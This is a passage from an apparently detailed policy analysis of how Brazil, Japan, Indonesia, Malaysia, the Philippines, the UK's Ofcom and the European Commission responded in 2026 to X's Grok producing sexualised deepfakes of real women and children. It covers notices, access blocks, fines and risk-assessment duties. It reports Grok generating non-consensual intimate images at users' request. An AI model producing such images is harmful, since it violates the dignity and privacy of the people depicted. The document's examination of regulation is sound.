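India does not appear to have tried to strip X of its immunity since. In February it tightened the conditions for immunity, requiring platforms to label AI-made images and generally remove unlawful posts within three hours of an official order, down from 36. The government had published a draft of the labelling rules in October 2025, two months before the surge in Grok images, so the scandal can explain at most the timing or severity of the new rules.

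### Brazil

On 20 January, Brazil's data protection agency (ANPD), national consumer secretariat (Senacon) and federal prosecutors' office (MPF) wrote jointly to X. The first two can impose administrative penalties on a company, and the prosecutors can sue it. By writing together, they avoided an argument about whether the problem was one of privacy, consumer safety or crime.

Brazilian authorities recommended that X stop Grok from producing sexualised images of children, and of adults who had not consented, and that it suspend the accounts responsible. They also gave X 30 days to set up a procedure for finding and removing the images already online. Recommendations are not binding in Brazil, but the authorities said they could take administrative measures or go to court if X did not comply. The January letter was therefore something between a request and a full warning, because it mentioned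 consequences in general terms but did not specify a penalty.

X replied that it had removed thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. On 11 February the authorities rejected this answer, saying that X had supplied no evidence and that their own tests had found continuing failures. ANPD and Senacon then ordered X to prevent the images or face daily fines, and the prosecutors demanded regular progress reports. It is unclear whether X ever paid a fine.

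X had reason to take the escalation seriously, because Brazil's Supreme Court had blocked the whole platform for more than five weeks in 2024 after X defied its orders. X came back online only after it complied and paid its fines.

### Does a warning need a consequence?

X answered India and Brazil, which had threatened it, but did not answer Japan in the first week. The three cases appear to fit the idea that a warning works only when it names a consequence.

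The timing weakens this comparison. Seven days after Japan's request, Onoda said X had not replied. Seven days after India's notice, the ministry had received only a reply it considered inadequate, and that came after an extension. X might have answered Japan in the second week without announcing it. The Cabinet Office also does not seem to have set a public deadline, which may have contributed to X's slowness as much as the lack of a penalty did.

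The case that naming consequences works is weaker if "works" means that Grok stopped making the images. X's January restrictions on editing images of real people applied worldwide, so Japan benefited from them as much as India did. Brazil's authorities were still finding failures in February, after they had raised the prospect of legal action. The named consequences seem to have led to replies and deletions, which took X little effort.

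Three cases also cannot separate the effect of a government's wording from the effect of its powers. India and Brazil used stronger language than Japan, but they also had stronger laws and a record of confronting X. The company's lawyers would have known about Brazil's 2024 shutdown of X whether or not Brazil's letter mentioned fines. They would also have known that the attorneys general could sue, whether or not their letter said so. A fair test would compare different letters to X from governments with similar powers.

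Later in the year, another Japanese ministry, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dealt with X under a stricter law, which requires large platforms to publish yearly figures on how they handle harmful posts. On 4 June the ministry formally required several platforms to report on gaps in what they had published, and on 24 July it found X Corp. and four other companies in breach. *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28* (2026) gave X until 31 August to correct its figures if it could and to submit an improvement plan, with progress reports every few months until April 2027. A company that ignores such a recommendation can receive a binding order, and breaking the order can lead to a fine.

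The ministry based its findings on reports that the companies submitted, so they evidently answered its formal demand. Their effort was uneven, since Meta and two Japanese companies had already set out how they would improve, while the ministry had to tell X and Google to draw up a plan. Publishing missing figures is also much easier than changing what an image generator will do, so the episode is better evidence that a formal demand can get a reply than that it can make a product safer.

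The working group's discussion of Article 16 is better evidence on the word "only", because it draws on the government's dealings with many companies. Some refused to cooperate when there was no penalty, which is why Japan now wants one. But the system worked in other cases, so a plain request can be enough for a company inclined to help. In January, X had given the Cabinet Office little sign that it was willing to help.

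## Blocking access in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Three Southeast Asian governments went further than Japan, India and Brazil by blocking Grok while they waited for a response. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January 2026, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three had restored access by early February, after X or xAI promised better safeguards.

### What an access block reaches

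In an access block, a ministry or regulator orders internet service providers to stop people in the country from reaching an online service, so the government does not need the foreign company's cooperation. Officials in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted on their own authority, whereas in Britain a court would have to order the block.

Internet providers usually block a site by its address. When a customer tries to open grok.com, the provider either gives no answer or redirects the customer to its own page. On 16 January, customers of the Philippine provider Globe got a security warning because their browsers had reached a Globe address containing the words "forbidden access", according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026). Earlier, the country's telecoms regulator had unregistered cryptocurrency exchanges blocked in much the same way.

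This method works for Grok's own website and app but not for Grok inside X, because replies from the @Grok account reach users through X's addresses, along with everything else on the platform. To stop those replies, a provider would have to block all of X, or X would have to switch Grok off in that country. Blocking grok.com alone would not stop the public replies, where much of the abuse took place, but it should still disable the "Edit Image" button on X, which sent users to the Grok website.

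The Philippine block followed this pattern. BitPinas found that Grok's standalone site and app were unreachable but that the chatbot was still available inside X. However, some people using X on their phones got a connection error when they tried it.

Malaysia's regulator told providers to restrict Grok on the web and on mobile devices. It later described this as a restriction on the Grok application "on the X platform", and AFP reported that Grok did not respond to its reporter in Kuala Lumpur on 11 January. The block may therefore have also covered Grok inside X, though that would probably have required X's help.

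Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, did not specify which Grok services she had blocked. On the morning of 12 January, two days after her announcement, the newspaper Kompas found that Grok still answered questions on its own site and inside X, as Ashri reported in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm "Deepfake" di Indonesia* (2026).

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
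| Block began | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Who ordered it | Communications ministry | Communications regulator | Telecoms regulator, at a ministry's request |
| Main legal basis | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012 |
| What it covered | Unclear, and incomplete after two days | Grok's site and app, possibly Grok inside X | Grok's site and app |
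| Access restored | 1 February, with conditions | 23 January | 21 January |
| Length | 22 days | 12 days | 5 days |

People could get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. A block also restricts only users inside the country. A man in Texas could still have Grok alter a photo of a woman in Jakarta and post the result on X, where her friends would see it.

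### Indonesia

Meutya called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, dignity and citizens' security. Alexander Sabar, the senior ministry official who supervises online services, said the ministry's initial findings showed that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornography made from real photos of Indonesians, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). ANTARA, the state news agency, reported that the ministry also summoned X to explain Grok's harmful effects and present concrete technical measures against them.

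The ministry relied on Article 9 of its Regulation 5 of 2020. Indonesia Window's *Indonesian government suspends access to Grok App* (2026) explains that the article requires providers to ensure that their systems do not "contain, facilitate, or disseminate" prohibited material. Because the article covers systems that "facilitate" such material, the ministry could act against a tool that makes illegal images without first deciding whether Grok or the user was the publisher.

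The regulation is based on a statute that lets the government block access to unlawful material online. A newspaper editor and an alliance of journalists challenged this power, but Indonesia's Constitutional Court upheld it in October 2021 (*Provision on Internet Restriction Declared Not Unconstitutional*, 2021).

Indonesia held out longest. On 26 January Meutya told members of parliament that Grok would stay blocked until the government was certain that it complied, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). Five days later the ministry announced that it would restore access because X Corp. had sent a letter with written commitments. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* lists four of them:

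- stronger technical safeguards;
- limits on access to certain features;
- tighter internal policies and enforcement;
- procedures for responding to incidents.

At least in the ministry's summary, X named types of measures but no measurable results, and it did not identify which features it would limit or promise that Grok would refuse any particular request. Sabar said the ministry would keep verifying and testing what X had done, and would block Grok again if it found violations. *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (Carmona, 2026) reports that he called the letter the basis for the ministry's evaluation and not the end of its monitoring. So Indonesia restored access first and planned to do much of the checking afterwards, although Meutya had spoken of certainty less than a week before.

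### Malaysia

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates online services, sent formal notices to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January requiring effective safeguards against illegal images. X Corp.'s replies on 7 and 9 January relied mainly on users to report bad content, according to *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, 2026). The MCMC decided that this did not address risks arising from the tool's design, and ordered a block on Grok on 11 January.

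The main legal basis for Malaysia's restriction was Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which makes it an offence to send obscene, indecent or grossly offensive material online with intent to annoy or harass. Fahmi Fadzil, the communications minister, also cited Malaysia's own Online Safety Act 2025. He said the restriction would remain until X complied, Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026) reported.

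On 13 January the MCMC announced that it had appointed lawyers to sue X and xAI. It argued that the companies could be liable even though users had generated the images, according to The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026). In Canada, the companies instead blamed the person who typed the request. The MCMC's threat was believable because it had sued the messaging service Telegram in 2025, but it does not appear to have filed a case against X or xAI by December 2026.

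The regulator sent further demands on 16 January, and Fahmi met X's representatives on 21 January. The next day he told parliament that people could no longer misuse Grok to generate sexually explicit or obscene images and videos, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). He also said the MCMC had recorded 17 complaints about Grok, including police reports, social media posts that tagged the regulator, and a report the MCMC had filed itself. The number is small, but people can complain only after they discover the image and work out whom to tell.

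Fahmi's assurance was probably too strong, because Conger and colleagues had just found that Grok's app and website still produced sexual content. However, xAI may have applied stricter filters in Malaysia.

Fahmi had said that the government might lift the block once testing had verified the safeguards, The Sun Malaysia reported. Officials later said instead that the MCMC had used documents and letters from X to confirm that several measures were working, according to The Star's *X has submitted proof of remedial action over Grok misuse, says Fahmi* (2026). When the commission lifted the block on 23 January, it cited X's "clarifications and initial confirmations" and promised continued monitoring, as quoted in The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026). It may also have tested Grok, but it did not publish any results.

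### The Philippines

Henry Aguda, head of the Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), announced on 15 January that officials were working on a block. The department formally requested it from the National Telecommunications Commission the next day, and the commission granted the request in less than 24 hours. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) reports that the department acted as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no recorded local cases. Aguda said the president had told officials to act before a potential harm reached the public.

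The legal basis looks weaker in the Philippines than in the other two countries. The Cybercrime Prevention Act punishes individuals for cybersex and child pornography. It once also allowed the Department of Justice to block illegal material without a court order, but the Supreme Court struck down that power in 2014. The DICT relied instead on the act's list of offences and on the state's general duty to suppress illegal uses of technology. Manila Standard's *PH's AI ban* (2026), an opinion column, accused the government of "bureaucratic overreach" and of neglecting the constitution. The 2014 ruling gives the constitutional objection some support.

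X had contacted Aguda with proposed "corrective measures" before the block began. The department replied that it wanted "concrete, enforceable actions, not just assurances". By 19 January the department had accepted that xAI had dealt with the immediate problem, but it did not give details of the fixes, according to Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI's fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026).

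xAI promised to disable features that could be used to create deepfakes and to exclude all pornography from Grok, including CSAM, as Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reported. Renato Paraiso, a senior official at the government's cybercrime centre, went further and said that Grok would no longer allow "any content manipulation". If he described the promise correctly, it was the broadest that any of the three governments obtained, and the easiest to test. An official in Manila could upload a holiday photo, ask Grok for any edit at all and see whether it refused.

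The government lifted the block on 21 January after what it called an inter-agency technical assessment. Paraiso said officials had checked the safeguards and were satisfied. But the DICT based its conclusion on information from xAI and planned to monitor the company's "self-policing", according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). Five days earlier, the department had asked for more than assurances, but it accepted something quite close to them.

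### The argument for blocking

Supporters of the blocks argued that the harm was continuing, that X's reporting tools worked only after an image existed, and that blocking access was the only sanction a government could apply within days.

The harm was clearly continuing when Indonesia and Malaysia acted. Oh's count was less than a week old, and xAI's only visible restriction was the paywall on public replies. The Philippine government had a weaker case, because X had already announced its worldwide limit on editing images of real people and the DICT knew of no local victims. Testers kept finding gaps in Grok, which justified some caution, but the department was mainly guarding against possible harm.

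The premise about reporting tools is sound, because a report can remove only an image that someone has found, and X did not always act on reports. An image that a user keeps in the Grok app may never be reported. Grok therefore needed filters that work before it makes an image, but a block is justified only if a government cannot get those filters by less restrictive means.

Malaysia could argue that it had tried a milder measure first. It had sent two notices and received replies to both within a week, but neither reply offered the safeguards it wanted. A lawsuit would have taken months at least. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) quotes Chew Han Ei, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, as saying that access to a tool "becomes a legitimate policy question" if its safeguards are not credible. The Philippines had less need to go beyond a threat,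 since X had offered changes before anyone lost access.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that a block would reduce the harm. A reduction is doubtful because the blocks did little about Grok's replies on X and nothing about users abroad. Blocks are better justified as a way to put pressure on the company. X sent representatives to meet Malaysia's minister ten days after the block there, and sent Indonesia written commitments within three weeks. The pressure clearly got officials a hearing and some promises, but X had announced its main restrictions on 14 January, before it promised anything to any of the three governments.

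### Whether the blocks were proportionate

A proportionate measure restricts no more lawful activity than its purpose requires. The main objection by that standard is that blocking Grok because some users abuse its image tool also stops people from using it to look things up, translate and write code. Switching off only image editing would have been fairer to everyone else, but only xAI could do that, and it had not done so by 10 January.

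The MCMC called its restriction "preventive and proportionate", and the best support for this is that it didn't block X itself. Blocking all of X would have been much more damaging, particularly in Indonesia, where X had about 25 million accounts, according to figures Ashri cites. The blocks were also short. Some Indonesian users complained of problems with direct messages and comments on X after Meutya's announcement, but it is not clear that the block caused them.

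Critics can also object to the breadth of the laws. "Obscene" and "indecent" can cover much more than fakes of real people, and Indonesia has used its Pornography Act against people who sell their own images on the subscription site OnlyFans, as Ang notes. Indonesia's Regulation 5 is even broader, so limits on its use depend heavily on officials' restraint. In July 2022 the government used it to block PayPal, Yahoo, the games store Steam and five other services because they had not registered with the ministry, according to a court brief by the International Commission of Jurists (2023).

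Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, attributes the blocks to the three governments' experience with blocking services. All three had done so before, over gambling and pornography among other things, so they had the legal and technical means ready. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, rejects religious conservatism as the explanation, arguing that the governments justified the blocks by digital safety, people's rights and the responsibility of platforms, and that other conservative societies with similar problems did not act so aggressively.

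Trajano is mostly right about the reasons officials gave. Meutya spoke of rights and dignity, and the MCMC stressed non-consensual images, women and children. But the MCMC also objected to "indecent" content, and Fahmi told parliament that the action was in line with the Rukun Negara, Malaysia's national creed, whose principles include belief in God and morality. xAI also went well beyond consent when it promised the Philippines that it would exclude all pornography, including images of invented adults that harm nobody. So the governments had good reason to act on non-consensual images, but two of them also accepted or welcomed a restriction on lawful sexual expression.

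Grok had been so harmful because it was easy to use, and a block adds a step that deters casual users even if determined ones get around it. These workarounds would be a serious objection if officials had treated the block as a complete solution. Two Indonesian experts who supported the block told Ashri that more was needed. Adila Alfa Krisnadhi of the University of Indonesia wanted the government to push for technical limits inside Grok, and Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who leads a group that fights online hoaxes, wanted it to block other undressing apps too. Trajano adds that users may move to less regulated services, so a government that blocks only the best-known tool may protect fewer people than it expects.

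The strongest objection to lifting the blocks is that all three governments gave up their leverage in return for promises. They could easily block Grok again, and Indonesia and Malaysia both warned of further action. But the effectiveness of such a warning depends on monitoring, and none of the governments said publicly which prompts it would test, how often, or how many failures it would tolerate. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available through Grok. A published test, repeated every month, would have given officials a clear basis for deciding whether to restore the block.

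The 35 US attorneys general sent their letter on the day Malaysia lifted its block. They were more sceptical of X's restrictions than the MCMC but, unlike the MCMC, could not themselves order internet providers to block Grok.

Pennsylvania once tried something similar with a 2002 law that let its attorney general have internet providers block websites carrying child sexual abuse images. A federal court struck the law down in 2004, after providers trying to block about 400 of these sites had also blocked more than a million lawful ones. A block on grok.com would be far more precise, because the address belongs to a single service. It would still cut off much lawful speech, and an American court would be very unlikely to allow that based on a regulator's order.

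## Platform safety duties in the United Kingdom

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must show that a platform has failed in a legal duty before it can fine the company, and only a court can restrict access. So British officials could not block Grok within a day, the way officials in Manila did. Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026. By early December it had issued no provisional notice, finding or fine.

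### What the Act requires of X

Under the Act, the platform decides whether a particular post breaks British law, and Ofcom judges whether the company had adequate systems and took appropriate steps to protect people in the UK. When it opened the case, Ofcom wrote that it was "not a censor" and that it did not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove.

If the student whose bar photo strangers altered had lived in Britain, Ofcom could not have ordered X to delete the picture. But X's reply that a post by one of those strangers broke no rules would have been evidence of how X handles complaints. One such reply would prove little by itself, but hundreds would suggest that X's complaints system does not work.

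Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the official page on the case, lists the duties that X may have failed to meet. For illegal content, X must:

- assess the risk that people will encounter it on the service;
- take proportionate measures to keep them from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and CSAM;
- minimise the time such content stays up, and remove it swiftly once X knows about it;
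- let users report it easily, and respond appropriately to their complaints.

These duties took effect in March 2025. They require proportionate measures, so an illegal image on X does not automatically mean that X has breached them. X can argue that its precautions were reasonable given the risks.

X is probably most exposed over its risk assessment. Ofcom officials told an audience in Edinburgh that the investigation centred on whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's image editing (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*). A platform must update its assessment before it makes any significant change to its service. The @Grok account began editing photographs about a month after the duty took effect, and the "Edit Image" button followed in December. Both look like significant changes, and journalists had already reported that users were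 using Grok to undress women in photographs before the button was added.

Baroness Thornton, a Labour peer, argued in the House of Lords on 14 January that X had either failed to assess Grok's risks or done it so incompetently that it "might as well not have bothered" (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026). She inferred this from the outcome, since X's assessment is not public. X may also have identified the risk and gone ahead anyway. In that case the assessment might be adequate, and the breach would be X's failure to reduce the risk.

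X has a better defence on prevention. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures, and a company that adopts them counts as having met the corresponding safety duty, though it must still assess its risks. The examples Ofcom gave in January were accessible complaint processes, well-resourced moderation teams and fast removal. These measures suit a platform whose users upload illegal pictures, but do little about an image generator built into the platform. X could try to show that it had followed the codes even while Grok was posting thousands of sexualised images an hour.

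In September, Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures may prevent a repeat of the Grok deepfakes, but they came too late to determine what X should have done in January.

### From evidence to penalty

Ofcom can gather evidence for an investigation by sending a company information requests, which the company is legally required to answer accurately, completely and on time. In September Ofcom fined a pornography provider £30,000 for ignoring one of these requests and another £700,000 for having no age checks.

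If Ofcom has reasonable grounds, based on the evidence, to believe that the company broke a duty, it issues a provisional notice of contravention with its reasoning and evidence. The company can then reply in full before Ofcom makes a final decision.

Ofcom's information requests resemble the civil investigative demands that US attorneys general can issue, and the public learns little from either. Ofcom confirmed that X had answered its first enquiries on time but refused to release the answer. Replying to a similar enquiry in *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom explained that the law generally bars it from disclosing what it learns about a business without that business's consent. It would not say whether X had submitted a risk assessment, which companies must carry out but have to hand over only when Ofcom formally asks.

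If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order the company to fix the problem and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Qualifying revenue is broadly what the company earns worldwide from the regulated service. A company with £2 billion in qualifying revenue could be fined up to £200 million.

Ofcom's fines can be difficult to collect. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, for a combined £135,000, less than 2% of that total. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, attributes this to an early focus on small services, mostly based overseas. He expects large companies to be more likely to pay and to have British assets that Ofcom could pursue. That seems right for X, which would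 find it much harder to disappear than an obscure pornography site.

In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment providers or advertisers to stop serving the platform, or internet providers to block it in the UK. It can do this only if the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Blocking X was therefore legally possible in January, when politicians were discussing a ban, but Ofcom stressed that the legal test was hard to meet.

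Griffiths adds that the breach must still be going on when Ofcom applies for a court order, and that even an interim order needs nearly as much evidence as a full one. If X's January restrictions worked, Ofcom probably could not obtain an order over Grok's images, although it could still fine X for what happened before. If the restrictions failed, Ofcom would need to prove that X was still in breach.

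### The investigation so far

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X and xAI both replied by the deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced limits on editing images of real people, Ofcom welcomed them but kept the case open. It sent X the first binding information requests the week after the investigation began and sent more later.

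In February and March, Ofcom also tested X, and Grok on X, using accounts and devices it controlled. It recorded how the functions worked, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates as it starts new research. Digital Policy Alert calls this a behavioural audit. The tests gave Ofcom evidence that did not depend on what X told it. But they began after the January restrictions, so they are better evidence of whether the fixes worked than of what Grok did at the height of the abuse. To establish what happened then, Ofcom needs posts from the time and X's internal records. It has not published the audit's results.

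In May, X promised Ofcom that it would do more about illegal hate and terrorist content. Figueiredo reported that this agreement is separate from the Grok case.

Ofcom's next public step was to narrow the investigation on 14 October. It had also been examining whether X kept children away from pornography, and had found that some age-restricted material remained available to users who had not proved they were adults, though only under specific conditions. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X changed its system immediately. Ofcom then set aside the duties on children's risk assessments, children's safety and complaints about content harmful to children. It made no findings on them and may return to them if new information emerges.

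Ofcom kept the duties on illegal content, which matter most for Grok's victims. It said the narrower focus would help it finish in a "timely and efficient way". Still, after nine months, the only change Ofcom had publicly credited to the investigation was a repair to age checks, though the case had started over a different problem.

Ofcom said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. It does not appear to have published one by early December, when the case was still open.

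### The same picture on X and in the app

If a man in Leeds uses Grok to alter a colleague's photo so that she appears almost naked, how far the Act applies depends on where he does it.

If a user tags @Grok in a thread, the resulting image appears on X. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Online Safety Act treats AI images that users share there like any other post. In this case xAI's @Grok account publishes the image, rather than the user. But the Act treats what a user makes with an automated tool as that user's content, so X's duties should still apply.

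The Act applies differently if he uses the standalone Grok app and keeps the picture. It does not cover a chatbot at all if the chatbot meets three conditions: people can interact only with it and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Grok can search the web and had a "spicy mode", so it probably does not meet all three.

The Act does not cover everything Grok makes. An image that a chatbot creates without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or if the user can share it with other users of the chatbot. The man's private picture can therefore fall outside the Act even when Grok is a regulated service.

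| What the man does | Does the Act cover the picture? | Who has a duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tags @Grok on X | Yes | X |
| Makes it in the app and posts it on X | Yes, once he posts it | X |
| Makes it in the app and keeps it, and it is not pornographic | Generally no | Nobody |
| Makes it in the app and keeps it, and it is pornographic | Possibly, but only for age checks | xAI |

The pornography rule would do little to help the colleague, because it requires a service to check that users are adults so that children do not see the material. If the man proves his age, xAI has met that duty, even though the woman in the picture never agreed to it.

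The private chat function inside X is a harder case. Only the user sees a picture made there, which suggests that the rule for private chatbot images applies. But X must also manage the risk that people use its service to commit priority offences, and that duty covers more than what other users see. Ofcom has not publicly explained how it would resolve this.

Because of these limits, Ofcom announced on 3 February that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images. It was still demanding answers from xAI and considering an investigation into its age checks, though it does not appear to have opened one since. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the announcement as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction is therefore too broad.

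Under the Act, X had to deal with each picture once a user posted it, but the company that could have refused to make it had no matching duty. There are reasonable grounds for treating a picture kept private differently from one posted publicly. Parliament wrote these duties mainly for services that spread content, a picture that nobody else sees does less harm than one in a public thread, and a man who makes such a picture already commits a crime himself. These reasons are weak for Grok, however, because the "Edit Image" button tied the standalone site so closely to X.

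Ofcom could not fill this gap by interpreting the Act more broadly, and it said any change to its powers was a matter for the government and Parliament. The government has since pursued new laws on chatbots and undressing tools. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK privacy regulator, opened its own inquiry into X and xAI.

### Was Ofcom too slow?

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, welcomed the investigation but warned that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay", Roch Valley Radio reported. In July the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into the Act and Ofcom's enforcement of it, citing evidence that the law was "not working as well as it should", according to Figueiredo. The committee's background note for its September questioning of Ofcom executives, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), mentioned criticism of Ofcom's "slow" and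 "reactive" approach.

Ofcom contacted X less than two weeks after the "Edit Image" button appeared and opened a formal investigation a week later, so the charge is unfair to its first response. Ofcom's conduct in the months before and after is harder to defend.

Users were asking Grok to undress women in May 2025, almost two months after X's duties on illegal content took effect. Ofcom does not appear to have taken any public action at the time. In November, more than 30 MPs and peers asked Ofcom to investigate urgently whether X was breaking the Act, according to PoliticsHome. Sir Ian Cheshire, who became Ofcom's chair in 2026, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that before the investigation Ofcom did not know what Grok had done with nudification and that "it just appeared" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Ofcom may well have lacked the technical details, but the practice had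 been in the news for seven months.

Ofcom has responded to criticism of its pace since January by saying that a rushed decision could collapse in court. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, wrote that following the required process would make any findings against X procedurally robust and ensure "that they stick" (quoted in Burton, *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*). Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom would not take "stupid risk profiles" in important legal cases.

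X has given Ofcom reason to be careful, because a company willing to go to court over requests for data would almost certainly contest a large fine. Cheshire said on 20 October that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. The three companies lost a challenge to Ofcom's demands for data about their content moderation, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. This was probably the same case, but it is unclear whether it involved any of the Grok requests.

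Due process explains the steps after a provisional notice better than it explains the long wait before one. The notice gives X the chance to see the case against it and reply. Ofcom needs reasonable grounds to believe that X broke a duty before it can issue one, and it had gathered X's answers and completed its planned audit months before October. It could perhaps have issued an early notice on the risk assessment alone, since the main questions there are whether X assessed Grok's editing tools before launch and whether it did so properly.

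The second question does involve judgement, because an assessment must be "suitable and sufficient". The day after the investigation opened, Figueiredo and Hersey (2026) warned in *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace* that the Act's emphasis on risk assessments, and the secrecy around them, made progress hard to predict. The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether Ofcom is being careful or merely slow. Dawes told a parliamentary committee in January that Ofcom was giving "deep thought" to how it could tell the public more about its dealings with large companies, according to *UK's Ofcom wants to go public on progress with supervised big companies* (Hersey, 2026).

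Some of the delay comes from the Act. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom require a company to take interim action in urgent cases without going to court first. With that power, Ofcom might have been able to make X switch off Grok's image editing in the first week of January while it investigated, instead of leaving X to decide what to restrict and when.

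## Systemic risk rules in the European Union

The European Commission already had a power like the one Griffiths wanted for Ofcom. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), it can order a very large platform to take interim measures without going to court first. The Commission opened proceedings against X over Grok on 26 January 2026, three days after the US attorneys general sent their letter. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have ordered interim measures or issued a preliminary finding.

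### Systemic risk and the single image

The DSA has separate rules for a single illegal picture and for harm caused by a platform as a whole. Under Article 6, which covers the single picture, a platform is liable for a user's illegal post only if it knows the post is illegal and doesn't remove it promptly. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* explains that a user's report can give the platform that knowledge. If the student whose bar photo strangers altered had lived in Paris, her report could have exposed X to liability for leaving the picture up, but only if the picture was clearly illegal, which a bikini edit may not be.

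The DSA does not define "systemic risk", but Article 34 lists what a platform must look for:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as dignity, privacy and free expression;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Of the systemic risks, only the risk of illegal content depends on whether a picture breaks the law. The Commission can therefore treat the mass editing of photos to put women in bikinis as harm to their dignity and privacy without deciding whether each picture counts as an intimate image. It also doesn't have to show that X could have stopped every picture. MediaLaws argues that the case depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether X dealt with it before the launch. Journalists reported in May 2025 that users were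 undressing women with Grok, so X would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the later abuse.

### What X had to do before a launch

These duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X has about 115 million, according to the European Commission's public enforcement log. The Grok case concerns three articles of the DSA.

Article 34 of *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) requires X to assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The assessment must cover X's service, its "related systems" and how people use the service. Article 35 requires X to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it finds. The measures must also respect fundamental rights, because deleting too much is itself a risk, as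 PPC Land notes. Under Article 42, X must send its assessments to the Commission and the Irish regulator, and later publish them.

X launched at least three features that could have needed a special assessment: Grok's image generator, its photo editor and the "Edit Image" button. The photo editor looks like the clearest case, since it let anyone alter a stranger's picture in public. X could argue that the button's impact was not critical because it made an existing abuse easier, but the surge that followed makes that argument hard to believe.

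Independent auditors also have to check each very large platform every year. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all nineteen reports from the first round of audits in 2024 and found that X was the only company to get a negative opinion on its risk assessment and mitigation duties. Most auditors had checked little more than whether a platform had the right procedures and paperwork, so X did badly on a fairly easy test. The audit took place before X let people edit photographs with Grok.

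### The proceedings of 26 January

The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. It is also investigating whether X carried out a special risk assessment before launching Grok's features and sent it to the Commission. The Commission wrote in its notice that the risks "seem to have materialised".

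*Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, from heise online, stated as fact that X had not done the risk assessment, although the Commission had only opened an investigation into the matter. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked X to produce the assessment. X had to do the assessment before launch, so writing one in February could not undo a breach.

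The Commission sent X a request for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, which included questions about antisemitic posts the @Grok account had made that summer, according to IT-Online, which reprinted the full press release. X therefore knew, three months before the "Edit Image" button appeared, that the Commission was examining Grok under the DSA.

On the same day in January, the Commission extended an older investigation, opened in December 2023, into X's recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. X had announced that it would switch to a recommender based on Grok. MediaLaws warns that such a system could promote Grok's own pictures and so multiply the harm. There is little public evidence that this happened in January. Grok's pictures mostly appeared in replies, which people usually see by opening a thread. A recommender that promoted the thread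 would still have widened the audience, but X holds the data that would show how often this happened.

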